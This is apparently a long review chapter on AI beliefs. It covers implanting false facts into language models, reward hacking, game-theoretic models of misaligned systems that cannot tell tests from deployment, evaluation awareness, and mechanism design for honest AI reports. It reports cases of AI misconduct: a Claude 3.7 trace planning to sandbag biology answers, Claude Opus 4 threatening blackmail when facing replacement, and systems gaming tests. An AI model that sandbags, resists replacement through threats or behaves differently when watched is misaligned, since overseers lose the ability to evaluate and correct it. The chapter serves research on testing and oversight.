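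Variety in the documents mattered more than realism. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents for direct questions, but much worse when the system had to apply the claim elsewhere.

### Claims about events and claims about laws

Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false claims, sorted by how plausible they were initially. As a stricter test of internal representation, they also trained a probe specifically to detect implanted falsehoods.

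| Kind of claim | Example | Did the strict probe catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the system's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | never |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | in two cases out of five |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | usually |
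| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | usually |

For events after the cutoff, the system often favoured the false version even before the extra training, so the training can't be the only reason it did so afterwards.

Whether the system believed the gravity claim depended on how belief was measured. After training, it used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, and the law affected its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues showed it a passage stating the law and asked it to find errors, it could identify the law as false.

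A law is harder to implant than an event partly because it has more consequences. Under an inverse-cube force no planet could keep a stable orbit, so nearly everything in the system's training data about years, moons and satellites is evidence against it. Very little else depends on one golfer's decision. Slocum and colleagues noticed the problem when writing their descriptions, because a world with a different law of gravity needs either a different length of year or something that keeps the year the same.

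But a claim isn't hard to implant just because it is general. Another of their false claims, that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, describes a regularity in how markets work. When they asked the trained system to improve a trading program, it built that regularity into its plan. The probability the system gave a claim before training was a good predictor of how well the claim could be implanted, accounting for around 60% of the variation on most measures. A law that contradicts little of what a system has read may be almost as easy to implant as an event.

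The trained system might only be role-playing someone who believes the claim, though Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against this. When they trained a system on chats that told it to pretend a claim was true, then removed the instruction, it no longer answered as if the claim were true. Yet training on documents labeled as false still implanted the more plausible claims. This suggests that learning to pretend has a different effect from learning to believe. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* still treats role-play as a concern, and points out that checking an implanted belief takes the same methods as checking any other, so implanting a belief doesn't make it easier to check.

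*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combines document training with prompting to teach a system to accept whatever facts appear in a marked part of its prompt. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the systems were still more likely to abandon those facts in a long argument than systems trained on documents about a single fact.

### A belief that doesn't guide later learning

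*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) added a test similar to the inductive-bias probe in that it looks at what a system learns next. The test concerned *reward hacking*, in which a system earns its reward without doing the task, for example by ending a program before the tests can run. Systems that learn to do this in training can start to misbehave in other ways, but telling a system during training that such hacks are acceptable prevents the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny asked whether a system that already believed the hacks were acceptable would still need to be told.

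They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. On tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, the model held this belief when asked directly, in related tasks and when challenged. They then rewarded the model for passing incorrect coding tests, so that hacking was rewarded. If the belief had worked like the instruction, the model would have learned to hack but otherwise behaved well. Instead, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for models that had learned to hack without the documents or the instruction.

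Jose and Stastny did get the intended effect with other documents, which linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances. Systems that later learned to hack also adopted those stances. They conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. Slocum and colleagues found something similar about plausibility, but in Jose and Stastny's case the usual tests did not predict the failure.

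The experiment used only one language model, and the belief was about what is acceptable, which is partly a value. The documents had also made the system behave somewhat worse on one test before it learned to hack, so they may have done more than add a belief. Still, anyone who wants a belief to shape what a system becomes should test directly whether it does, because good answers about the belief didn't predict whether it would in this experiment.

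### Simulation Theology

Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes giving AI systems a worldview called *Simulation Theology*, in which the world is a computer simulation meant to train humanity. If an AI system harms people, it spoils the simulation, and the creator becomes more likely to shut the simulation down, ending the system too. The creator sees everything, so deception can't succeed. Like Xu and colleagues' plan to limit what a system can believe about detection, the proposal tries to make bad behaviour look as if it won't benefit the system.

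As evidence, Habdank cites psychology research in which people with psychopathic traits behaved less antisocially if they believed in a god who watches and punishes. Habdank notes that the pattern varies between groups, for instance by gender. Such findings may not show that the belief caused the behaviour, since a strict upbringing could produce both. They also don't show that the effect would carry over to software. Habdank presents the worldview as a hypothesis and outlines experiments to test it.

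The main objection is that a system can repeat a worldview without holding it. Training on documents would probably produce fluent answers about the simulation, but Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts and list larger systems of belief as an open problem. Jose and Stastny's system passed most of the same tests but didn't learn the way its stated belief implied it would.

This worldview would also be unusually hard to test, because everyday life looks the same in a simulation, whereas cakes baked at 450°F come out differently. The worldview should mainly make the system treat people well, but a system that had simply learned to treat people well would behave the same way. An experimenter could tell the two apart by telling the system that the simulation's creator had lost interest in humans. A system acting on the worldview would then have no reason to protect people, so the better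 the implanting worked, the more people's safety would depend on the system never doubting the story.

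## An AI system that cannot tell a test from real use

Whether an AI system's whole world is a simulation is an open-ended question, because nobody can list every possible creator, purpose and ending, let alone give each one a probability. Economists who study AI testing ask a narrower question. In their models, the system knows that it is either in a test or in real use and how many tests there will be, and is unsure only which situation it is in now. Its self-locating belief then follows from the rules of the model. These models grew out of a puzzle about a man driving home from a bar.

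### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver planning his trip home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (a payoff of 0), the second takes him home (4), and if he passes both he spends the night in a motel (1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all this before he sets out.

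Game theorists say that someone has *imperfect recall* if he loses information he once had. The driver has an extreme form of it called *absentmindedness*, because he can't distinguish an earlier point on his route from a later one. He therefore can't plan to do different things at the two exits. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, but he can do better by leaving the choice to chance. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit he reaches, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and ends up at the motel with probability *p*². His plan is worth

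4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²,

which is highest when *p* is 2/3. The plan is then worth 4/3.

When he reaches an exit and reconsiders, the plan no longer looks best. Under this plan, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on two trips out of three. Over many trips, three out of every five exits he sees are first exits, so he assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first. If he can now choose a new *p* for this exit and any later one, the new plan is worth 4*p* − 3*p*² at the first exit and 4 − 3*p* at the second. When he weights these values by 3/5 and 2/5, the best *p* is 1/3, which is worth 1.8, while the old plan is worth 1.6.

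So he wants to exit more often than he planned, even though his tastes haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an exit. The only plan he wouldn't want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, and at the bar that plan is worth only about 1.19.

Piccione and Rubinstein suggest, as one possible diagnosis, that the driver's problem doesn't fit Savage's framework. Savage's states of the world don't depend on what the person does, but "I am at the second exit" can be true only if the driver continued at the first.

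### What to believe at an exit

The driver got 3/5 by counting exits. He could also count trips. One trip in three ends at the first exit. The other two include both exits, so he might split their combined probability of 2/3 equally between the exits. The probability that he is at the first exit is then 1/3 + 1/3, or 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein count exits but find counting trips reasonable too.

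Philosophers have the same disagreement about the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which researchers toss a fair coin while a woman sleeps. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first awakening before the second. Philosophers disagree about how probable she should think heads is when she wakes. Adam Elga argued for 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads. David Lewis argued for 1/2, because the coin was fair and she always knew she would wake. Counting exits corresponds to Elga's answer, called *thirding*, and counting trips corresponds to Lewis's, called *halving*.

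Piccione and Rubinstein give an example with the same structure in which halving loses money. At each awakening, somebody offers Beauty a bet that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A halver considers the bet favourable and accepts. Half the time she wins $1.10, but half the time she accepts twice and loses $2.

This argument for thirding assumes that she judges each bet on its own. If she instead expects to make the same choice at every awakening, accepting is worth ½ × 1.10 − ½ × 2, or −45 cents. She therefore declines, even though she still thinks heads has a probability of 1/2.

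### Matching a belief with a decision theory

The two ways of judging the bet correspond to two theories of rational choice. In *causal decision theory*, an agent values an act by what it causes. A driver who follows this theory treats his behaviour at the other exit as fixed and decides only what to do at this one. In *evidential decision theory*, an agent values an act by what it would be evidence for. If the driver continues at this exit, that is evidence that he continues whenever he is in this position, and also evidence about whether he has already passed an exit.

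Either theory can lead the driver back to his original plan, but only if he pairs it with the right belief. Here is the probability of continuing that each combination settles on:

| | Thirding | Halving |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | 67% | 74% |
| Evidential decision theory | 53% | 67% |

For example, suppose a causal thirder expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Exiting and continuing at the current exit are then both worth 1.6 to him, so he has no reason to change his plan.

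*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) gives an example of how a mismatch between an agent's beliefs and her decision theory can lead to bad choices. Suppose Beauty can choose "left", which pays $5 if the coin landed heads, or "right", which pays $2 at each awakening if it landed tails. Before the experiment, always choosing left has an expected value of $2.50 and always choosing right has an expected value of $2. When an evidential thirder wakes, she gives tails a probability of 2/3 and expects right to pay $4 in total if the coin landed tails. She therefore values right at $2.67 and left at $1.67, and chooses right. She has counted the extra awakening twice, once in her belief and once in her winnings. A causal halver never counts it, so if left paid $3, she would choose left even though the best advance plan would be to choose right.

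*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) bases its solution concepts on the two matching pairs and notes that they agree in any game without absentmindedness. But the match isn't a general defence of halving. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* also describes a game in which an evidential halver picks an option worth 4/3 in advance over one worth 2.

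An observer who sees the driver continue two times out of three can't tell what chance he assigns to being at the first exit. He could be a causal thirder, who puts it at 3/5, or an evidential halver, who puts it at 2/3. In the case of the clerk and the cyclist, the observer had to know a person's tastes to infer a belief. Here the observer knows the driver's tastes exactly, but would also have to know how he reasons from beliefs to actions.

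Economists still disagree about whether there was ever a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that there wasn't, because the driver at one exit can decide only what to do there and so shouldn't choose a new plan for both. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, replied that this assumption is plausible but not required. A driver who changes his mind at one exit might reasonably expect to do the same at the next, since he will face identical circumstances. They concluded that formal theory can clarify the different ways of reasoning but can't be used to choose between them.

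### Testing a system that forgets

A developer could put an AI system in the driver's position by making tests look like real work and erasing the system's memory after each task. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, analyse what she would gain. Their system is either aligned, so that it wants what the developer wants, or misaligned. She doesn't know which, but gives misalignment a probability π. Every task offers a good action and a bad one, and the game runs as follows:

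1. The developer chooses a number of tests, *N*, and a rule for deciding from the results whether to deploy the system.
2. The system learns whether it is aligned or misaligned.
3. It carries out *N* simulated tasks.
4. The developer applies her rule.
5. If she deploys the system, it carries out the real task.

In real use, the developer gets *G* from the good action and loses 1 from the bad one. A misaligned system gets *R* from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. If the developer doesn't deploy the system, everyone gets 0, so a misaligned system would rather not be deployed than take the good action in real use. Test results matter to it only because they affect whether it is deployed.

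If the system always knows whether it is being tested, the tests cannot distinguish an aligned system from a misaligned one. Both types behave well in every test, and a misaligned one then takes the bad action as soon as it is in real use.

When the system can't tell, it has to use the same probability of good behaviour, *g*, for every task. Suppose the developer deploys only after a perfect record. A misaligned system then expects

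*g*ᴺ × [*R*(1 − *g*) − *g*].

The first part is its chance of passing all *N* tests, which rises with *g*. The second is what it gains from deployment, which falls with *g*. If it always takes the bad action, it is never deployed and gets 0. If it always takes the good one, it is deployed and gets −1. It does best in between, with

*g* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1).

These are the results when *R* is 1. The last column is the system's self-locating belief at any task, worked out by thirding:

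| Tests | Good behaviour on each task | Chance of passing every test | Belief that this task is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 11% | 5% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.3% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.04% | 0.004% |

More tests make the system surer that it is being tested, so it behaves better on each task. But they also give it more chances to misbehave, and Chen and colleagues prove that this second effect always outweighs the first. With enough tests, the developer will almost certainly catch a misaligned system, a result the researchers call the *screening effect*.

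The system in the bottom row misbehaves on more than half its tasks even though it believes each one is almost certainly a test. Its choice matters only if it reaches real use, and reaching real use is worthless to it unless it sometimes takes the bad action there. An observer who assumed that a system misbehaves only when it thinks a task is real would wrongly conclude that this one thinks most of its tasks are real.

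### Deploying a misaligned system on purpose

Screening is the developer's best option when *R* is at most 1/*G*. If both *R* and *G* are larger, she may profit from deploying even a misaligned system, provided the tests have made it behave well enough.

Suppose *R* is 9 and *G* is 1. The system now gains so much from one bad action that it is willing to take the good action up to 90% of the time in exchange for deployment. The developer runs many tests and deploys any system that behaves well in at least a set share of them, slightly below 90%. A misaligned system does best by staying just above this cutoff, because the law of large numbers makes it almost certain to pass there and almost certain to fail below. Since it cannot tell tests from real use, it also takes the good action nearly 90% of the time once deployed. This is the *disciplining effect*. If half of all systems are misaligned,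 the developer's expected payoff is about 0.9, compared with 0.5 if she could identify every misaligned system and deploy only the others.

This works only if the developer can commit to her rule. Once she expects a misaligned system to behave well 90% of the time, she would rather deploy it even after a bad result. But a system that foresees this has no reason to behave well. Chen and colleagues show that without commitment she can do no better than perfect screening. In the example, the misaligned system would then take the good action half the time, so deploying it would be worth exactly nothing to her. Two tests would be enough.

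To analyse the game without commitment, they used an equilibrium concept from *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018), because an ordinary Nash equilibrium may not exist when forgetful players have to randomise afresh at each decision. That paper extends the causal-thirding solution of the driver's problem to games with several players and proves that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind.

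The developer can also create uncertainty without erasing anything, by randomising the number of tests. Suppose she draws a number from 0 to 99, each equally likely, and deploys the system after that many tests if its record is perfect. When *R* is 1, a misaligned system's best response is to take the bad action on the first task, which is a test 99 times out of 100. But she has to follow the rule even when she draws 0, and then she must deploy a system she has learned nothing about.

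This scheme fails if the developer can't commit. A misaligned system that remembers how many tasks it has done knows that the hundredth must be real and will misbehave there. After 99 good results, the developer's opinion of the system hasn't improved, because she knows that a misaligned system would have produced them too. Chen and colleagues prove that, without commitment, she does no better in any equilibrium with perfect recall than by acting on her original value of π, so the tests help only if the system forgets.

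### What the system has to know

The system in this model does not know whether it is in a test or in real use, but it knows everything else, including the number of tests, the developer's rule and what each action leads to. It assigns no probability to being in a third kind of situation, such as a demonstration or a training exercise, or to having misunderstood what the tests are for. Chen and colleagues can calculate the last column of the table because they replaced an open question about the system's world with a short list of possible positions in a known game.

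They also assume that the system reasons in one of the two ways that keep the driver to his plan. They point out that if the system's design let a developer choose how it reasons, she might deliberately combine evidential decision theory with thirding. The system's behaviour would then depart from the formula above, just as a driver who reasons this way continues only 53% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also assume that the developer can simulate the real task convincingly and recognise every bad action in a test. They suggest that a mathematical proof would be easy to check, but long projects with high economic value might be hard to simulate and grade. They leave out what happens after a system fails a test. A misaligned system might behave worse if it expected its replacement to have similar goals, since it would then lose less by failing. They also note that repeatedly running a system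 with altered memories may be unethical if AI systems have interests of their own.

If a misaligned system prefers the bad action but would still rather behave well in real use than not be deployed, the developer can make it behave well all the time, whether or not it forgets and whether or not she can commit. The interesting results depend on the harsher assumption about its goals.

Economists have begun to treat an AI agent's memory as something to design in games with several players as well. Hadfield and Koh report that Koh and Sanguanmoo developed *memory correlated equilibrium* for this purpose in 2025, and that imperfect memory can help or harm efficiency in games.

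### How evidence moves the odds

A real system would usually notice some evidence about whether its task is a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 tests followed by 10,000 real uses. For a system that always passes, one task in 11 is a test, so before looking at a task, it should put the chance that the task is a test at about 9%.

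Suppose a feature appears in 30% of 1,000 tests and 3% of 10,000 real uses, or 300 tasks of each kind. By Bayes' rule, a system that notices the feature should raise its estimated probability of a test to 50%. If the feature is absent, 700 tests and 9,700 real uses remain, and the estimate should fall to about 7%.

The absence of evidence can matter more than this. Kovařík and colleagues consider a system that either sees something conclusive or sees nothing informative at all. What it should infer from seeing nothing depends on where the conclusive evidence usually turns up:

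| Where conclusive evidence appears | Tests without it | Real uses without it | Chance of a test, given nothing informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 90% of real uses, never in tests | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| In 90% of tests, never in real uses | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

In both rows, the system sees nothing, yet it draws opposite conclusions. To predict its belief, an observer has to know how often the system expects to see evidence in each situation. Those expectations are part of its world model.

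Adding tests can also fail in the case described in the first row. If a misaligned system can count on recognizing real use when it comes, it may behave well in every test, and the developer would then learn nothing from running more tests.

Chen and colleagues show that this cannot happen if everything the system might observe in real use also turns up in tests with at least some fixed probability. Under that condition, their screening result holds however much partial information the system has. A misaligned system that behaved well too often after every possible observation would lose by being deployed. So after at least one observation, it must take the bad action with a probability of at least 1/(*R* + 1). If that observation keeps recurring in tests, the system will eventually take the bad action in one of them and reveal that it is misaligned.

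A system could thus be right nearly all the time about whether it is being tested and still fail. Suppose *R* is 1 and the observation after which it misbehaves occurs in 99% of real uses but only 1% of tests. It then has at least a 0.5% chance of taking the bad action in each test, and at most a 0.7% chance of a perfect record over 1,000 independent tests. The average accuracy of the system's guesses matters less to the developer than whether the system sees anything in real use that never appears in her tests.

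### Worlds that no observation separates

At the other extreme, every observation might be as likely in a test as in real use. Under Bayes' rule, the system's odds would then never change. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) defines exactly when this happens. The title refers to the thought experiment in which a computer feeds signals to a brain in a vat, and the brain can't tell that it has no body.

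They start with what they call an *interface*. For every sequence of actions an agent might take, the interface gives the probability of every sequence of outcomes it might receive:

P(*y*₀, …, *y*ₜ | *a*₀, *a*₁, …), for every time *t*,

where *a* stands for actions and *y* for outcomes. A world model is a set of hidden states that could produce these probabilities. It has to meet two conditions. Given the current state and action, the earlier history must add nothing to the prediction of the current outcome, and future actions must not affect past states. Two worlds are equivalent for an agent if they generate the same interface, whatever goes on behind it.

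For example, Carla believed that a coin had a fixed bias and that every bias from 0 to 1 was equally likely. Now imagine a machine that contains an urn instead of a coin. The urn starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". Whenever the agent presses a button, the machine draws a ball, shows its label, and puts the ball back along with another of the same kind.

| | Coin with a fixed bias | Urn that gains a ball each time |
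|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | the bias, which never changes | the balls in the urn, which change with every draw |
| Chance of heads at first | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance of heads after one head | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Chance of heads, heads, tails | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The two columns match for sequences of any length. In one world, a permanent fact explains the pattern of results, and each toss only provides evidence about it. The other world has no such fact, and each result changes the chances of the next. An agent that can only press the button and read the display will never find out which world it is in, however intelligent it is.

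The two worlds are equivalent only while the agent's abilities stay the same. If the agent could also remove a ball from the urn, it would have an action with no counterpart for the coin, so the two worlds would have different interfaces. The sleeping pill had the same effect in the diagnosis example.

This is useful to developers who want to test a system in a simulated environment. Rosas and colleagues point out that a simulation for testing a simple robot needs only the features that affect the robot's interface, not the quantum physics of the whole planet. They recommend that a designer consider all the world models that are equivalent from the agent's side and choose one that suits the purpose. One world model might need the least memory, while another might be easier to understand or to run backwards to trace the cause of a bad outcome. They show that no single world model has all these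 advantages.

Every interface has at least one world model, because a simulation could store everything that has happened so far and calculate the next probabilities from that. To build one, a designer must first know the interface. She might measure it for a robot in a closed room, but for a language model that talks to millions of people and uses the internet, she would need the probability of every reply to every possible message, including messages the system has never sent. A test that matches only the system's usual behaviour could still differ from real use when the system tries something new.

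Even if the match were perfect, which world the system is in could still matter to it. Chen and colleagues' misaligned system has a goal in the real world, and a successful simulation gives it the same experience without achieving that goal. Another system's goal might depend only on the signals it receives, which Rosas and colleagues allow to include a reward. Tests and real use would be worth the same to that system, so its belief about which one it was in would not affect what it did. A system that acts as though a task is real may therefore believe that it is, or it may have a goal that doesn't depend on whether the task is real.

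### When a system says it is in a test

Hadfield and Koh's claim that AI agents will not be able to tell the laboratory from the real world now looks too strong, at least for some tests. Kovařík and colleagues report that language models in ordinary use have correctly recognised evaluations, and sometimes their purpose. On benchmarks of this ability, they describe the scores of systems available in 2025 as "non-trivial but also not particularly impressive", and they expect the scores to improve.

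One of their examples is a passage of reasoning by Claude 3.7, an Anthropic language model. In the scenario, documents stated that a high score on biology questions would prevent the model's deployment. The model worked out the correct answers, then planned to give some wrong ones to keep its score below the limit. It then wrote that the situation seemed to be "a test of ethical behavior", reconsidered, and submitted the correct answers.

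When the AI system planned the wrong answers, it had already written that it was being tested for readiness to be deployed, so coming to believe it was in a test does not explain why it then behaved well. Its account of what the test was for had changed. A model with only two situations, test and real use, cannot represent that change. The developer would need at least three hypotheses to predict the answers, and a system that speculates about its examiners can always come up with more.

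One transcript can't show that the change of mind caused the change of answers. The model might have submitted correct answers anyway and also produced a suitable reason. An experimenter could run the same scenario many times and compare the answers in runs where the model did and didn't mention an ethics test. Even a large difference could have another cause, such as general caution that affects both what the model writes and what it does. Stronger evidence would come from changing the model's internal representation of its situation, as with the force in the orbit network, and seeing whether its answers changed.

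A system can behave differently in tests and in real use without saying, or even thinking, that it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode. They also describe an experiment by Wilke and colleagues with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The researchers measured how fast the organisms copied themselves during particular episodes and removed the fast ones. The organisms evolved to copy themselves slowly in those episodes and fast at all other times. The cars and the organisms have an as-if belief about being in a test, and that may be all that matters to a developer deciding whether her tests are reliable. But neither system makes statements about what it believes, so asking it would not have helped.

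A system might correctly say that it is in a test and behave exactly as it would in real use, but its statement may still reflect a real belief. Chen and colleagues' aligned system takes the good action everywhere, so it would behave the same way whether it was certain it was in a test, certain it was in real use, or undecided. A belief about being in a test can affect a system's choices only if the system wants to do different things in the two situations.

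The same uncertainty makes bad results harder to interpret. Kovařík and colleagues report an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing the model's tests before release. In a scenario where the model was going to be replaced by another, it threatened to reveal someone's extramarital affair at a rate of 84%. That rate is strong evidence of how the model might act outside the laboratory if it took the scenario to be real, but much weaker evidence if it took the scenario to be fiction and played along.

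Yamin and colleagues' test for diagnoses could help here. Suppose a system is given 200 tasks, 100 of which are tests, and says that each has a 50% chance of being a test. It behaves well in 95 of the tests but only 60 of the real tasks. Of the 45 tasks where it behaves badly, five are tests, so its behaviour contains information about its situation that its statements do not. It may be hiding what it believes, or it may have no opinion and find the real tasks harder. To rule out the second explanation, the experimenter would have to use the same tasks in both situations, but then the system might have no way to tell them apart.

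In one respect, this belief is easier to investigate than most meta-level beliefs, because the experimenter knows whether she is running a test. She could offer the system a bet on whether it is being tested and settle the bet immediately. But as with the tornado, the offer might change the belief it was meant to measure. She could make the offer in a separate conversation, but she would then have to assume that the system had the same belief in both.

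## A mechanism for AI agents whose beliefs are unknown

Someone who puts several AI agents to work often has no answer to check their replies against, and she may not know what the agents can do, want or believe. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study how she could still get honest replies and useful actions by choosing the agents' rewards. *Mechanism design* is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people with private information and their own aims produce the result the designer wants. Auctions are the usual example.

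### What an agent's type contains

Bergemann and colleagues put everything private about an agent into its *type*. Take an AI agent that waters a farm's fields. Its type has four parts:

- the actions it can take, such as opening the valves or ordering more water. The designer knows every action that any agent might have, but not which of them this one has.
- its preferences, which give a number to each combination of an action and a state of the world. The agent may want greener fields than the farmer is willing to pay for.
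- its belief, which gives a probability to each state, such as 30% to rain.
- its information, meaning the signals it may receive before it acts and how likely each one is in each state. It may be able to read a forecast that is right 80% of the time.

The agent reports a type to the designer, who replies with a recommendation. The agent then sees its signal and acts, and it gets its own utility from the result plus a reward from the designer. The rewards must ensure that the agent can't gain by lying in its report, ignoring the recommendation, or doing both. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the designer loses nothing by considering only schemes that ask agents for their types and make it best for them to answer honestly and obey. Economists call such a result a *revelation principle*. In this version, agents can pretend to be less capable than they are but can't fake abilities they lack.

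*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the framework to types that change over time, so that an agent's reports and actions affect what the designer later lets it do.

A lone agent needs only a first-order belief. With several agents, each agent's best choice depends on what the others will do, which depends on what they believe. Each agent's type must therefore include beliefs about the other agents' beliefs.

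### Beliefs about beliefs

Bergemann and colleagues use an example with two agents and a state that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the state is 1, both agents have type H. If the state is 0, one agent, picked at random with equal probability, has type L.

| State | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | H | 1/2 |
| 0 | H | L | 1/4 |
| 0 | L | H | 1/4 |

Each agent sees only its own type. An agent has type H with probability 3/4, and in two thirds of those cases its co-player has type H too. An agent with type L can be sure that its co-player has type H. These facts produce a belief hierarchy for each type:

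| Belief about | Type H | Type L |
|---|---|---|
| the state | 2/3 that it is 1 | certain that it is 0 |
| the co-player's belief about the state | 2/3 that the co-player gives state 1 a probability of 2/3, and 1/3 that it is certain of state 0 | certain that the co-player gives state 1 a probability of 2/3 |
| the co-player's belief about this agent's belief about the state | 2/3 that the co-player is unsure what this agent believes, and 1/3 that it is certain this agent gives state 1 a probability of 2/3 | certain that the co-player gives a chance of only 1/3 to this agent being certain of state 0 |

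An agent of type L therefore knows the state and knows that its co-player thinks the agent probably doesn't. The table could be extended indefinitely.

In general, the first level also covers what the co-player can do and what it wants. If Δ(*X*) means the set of all probability distributions over *X*, the levels are

level 1 = Δ(states × co-player's actions and preferences),

level 2 = Δ(states × co-player's actions and preferences × co-player's level 1),

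and so on, with the co-player's level 2 taking the place of its level 1 at the next step. Bergemann and colleagues require a hierarchy to be *coherent*, which means that its levels must agree where they overlap. An agent can't give state 1 a probability of 2/3 at the first level and 1/2 at the second.

### The universal type space

Nobody can write down infinitely many levels, so in the 1960s the economist John Harsanyi defined each type by its belief about the state and the other agents' types. The three rows of the first table define the types this way, and every level of both hierarchies follows from them. But a small table leaves out most possible beliefs. For example, neither type in this one thinks the two states are equally likely. A modeller could add a type that does, and then another, with no obvious place to stop.

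Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1985 that, for a given list of states, there is a *universal type space* that contains every coherent hierarchy of probabilities. Each infinite hierarchy in the space amounts to a single belief about the state and the other agents' types, so no further level is needed. *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank* (Heifetz and Samet, 1998) explains that the space is universal because any other model of probabilistic beliefs about those states fits into it in exactly one way that keeps everyone's beliefs the same.

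A modeller who uses this space can't accidentally leave out something one agent might believe about another. Bergemann and colleagues build such a space for AI agents, though they say nobody knows whether present systems have beliefs this elaborate. They offer it as a benchmark that will still apply if future systems reason about each other better than people do.

The probabilities in the first table describe a moment before either agent knows its type. *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* argues that if the table is only a convenient way to write down two hierarchies, that moment never happened, so it is unclear what an assumption about the agents' beliefs at that moment means. If the moment was real, the author considers the resulting theory distinctly non-Bayesian. For AI agents, such a moment might sometimes be real, since two copies of one network are identical until they receive different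 prompts. Bergemann and colleagues don't depend on such a moment, because they let agents start from different priors.

### Scoring one agent against another

Suppose each of the two agents chooses 0 or 1. The designer gets 1 if both choices match the state and 0 otherwise. Each agent gets 1 for choosing 1 and 0 for choosing 0, whatever the state. Left alone, both always choose 1, and the designer succeeds half the time.

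If she knew their types, she would always succeed by recommending 1 when both are H and 0 otherwise. But an agent of type L has a reason to claim to be H, because its co-player is H and so the lie changes the recommendation from 0 to 1.

The designer's reward has two parts, one of which cancels the agent's own preference. She takes away 1 from an agent that follows a recommendation to choose 1, and sets an infinite penalty for ignoring any recommendation. The agents now obey, but they are indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

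The other part is a score that depends on both reports. If β is the belief that goes with the type an agent reports, and *r* is its co-player's report, the score is

2β(*r*) − [β(H)² + β(L)²].

For a report of H, the bracket is (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 5/9. For a report of L, it is 1. The scores are:

| Agent's report | Co-player reports H | Co-player reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 4/3 − 5/9 = 7/9 | 2/3 − 5/9 = 1/9 |
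| L | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

An agent of type H that expects an honest co-player gets ⅔ × 7/9 + ⅓ × 1/9 = 5/9 on average if it tells the truth. If it claims to be L, it gets ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 1 = 1/3. An agent of type L is sure that its co-player will report H, so it gets 1 for telling the truth and 7/9 for lying.

An agent that claims to be L is betting that its co-player is H, and it loses heavily if the co-player isn't. Type L is sure that the co-player is H, but type H isn't. Either type expects a payoff 2/9 higher from honesty than from lying, which is the squared distance between their beliefs, (1 − 2/3)² + (0 − 1/3)². When both agents are honest and obedient, the designer succeeds every time.

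Bergemann and colleagues prove that a score like this can support any rule the agents are able to carry out. Types may differ in what they want, so an agent might gain something by lying that the first part of the reward doesn't cancel. If an agent can gain at most *M* this way, and the smallest squared distance between two types' beliefs is δ, the designer should multiply the score by at least *M*/δ. In the example, the two types want the same thing, so any positive multiple works. But if *M* is 1, and one type thinks its co-player has a 50% chance of being H while another thinks the chance is 51%, then δ is 0.0002 and the designer has to multiply the score by at least 5,000.

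Some experimental evidence supports a related method. Bergemann and colleagues report that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) scored language models' answers against one another without a table of beliefs. Another model, acting as an expert, estimated the probability of one participant's answer given another's. Training on answers ranked by these scores recovered most of the accuracy that deceptive training had removed. The method worked better when the participants were larger relative to the expert.

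### What honesty depends on

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Rewards cost the designer nothing and have no limit in either direction.
- Her list of possible types is finite, and each type is sure that its co-players are on the list as well.
- She knows what each type on the list wants and believes, though not which type an agent has.
- No two types of an agent have the same belief about its co-players.
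- Any type can claim to be any other.

The assumption of distinct beliefs would fail in the example if a separate coin toss determined each agent's type. Both types would then have the same belief about the co-player, and the designer couldn't tell them apart with any score against the co-player's report. An aligned and a misaligned version of an AI system might also share a belief about their co-players if they had learned the same things about the agents they worked with. The observer of the clerk and the cyclist couldn't separate beliefs from tastes, but here the designer can learn an agent's tastes from its beliefs, only because no belief on her list goes with two different tastes.

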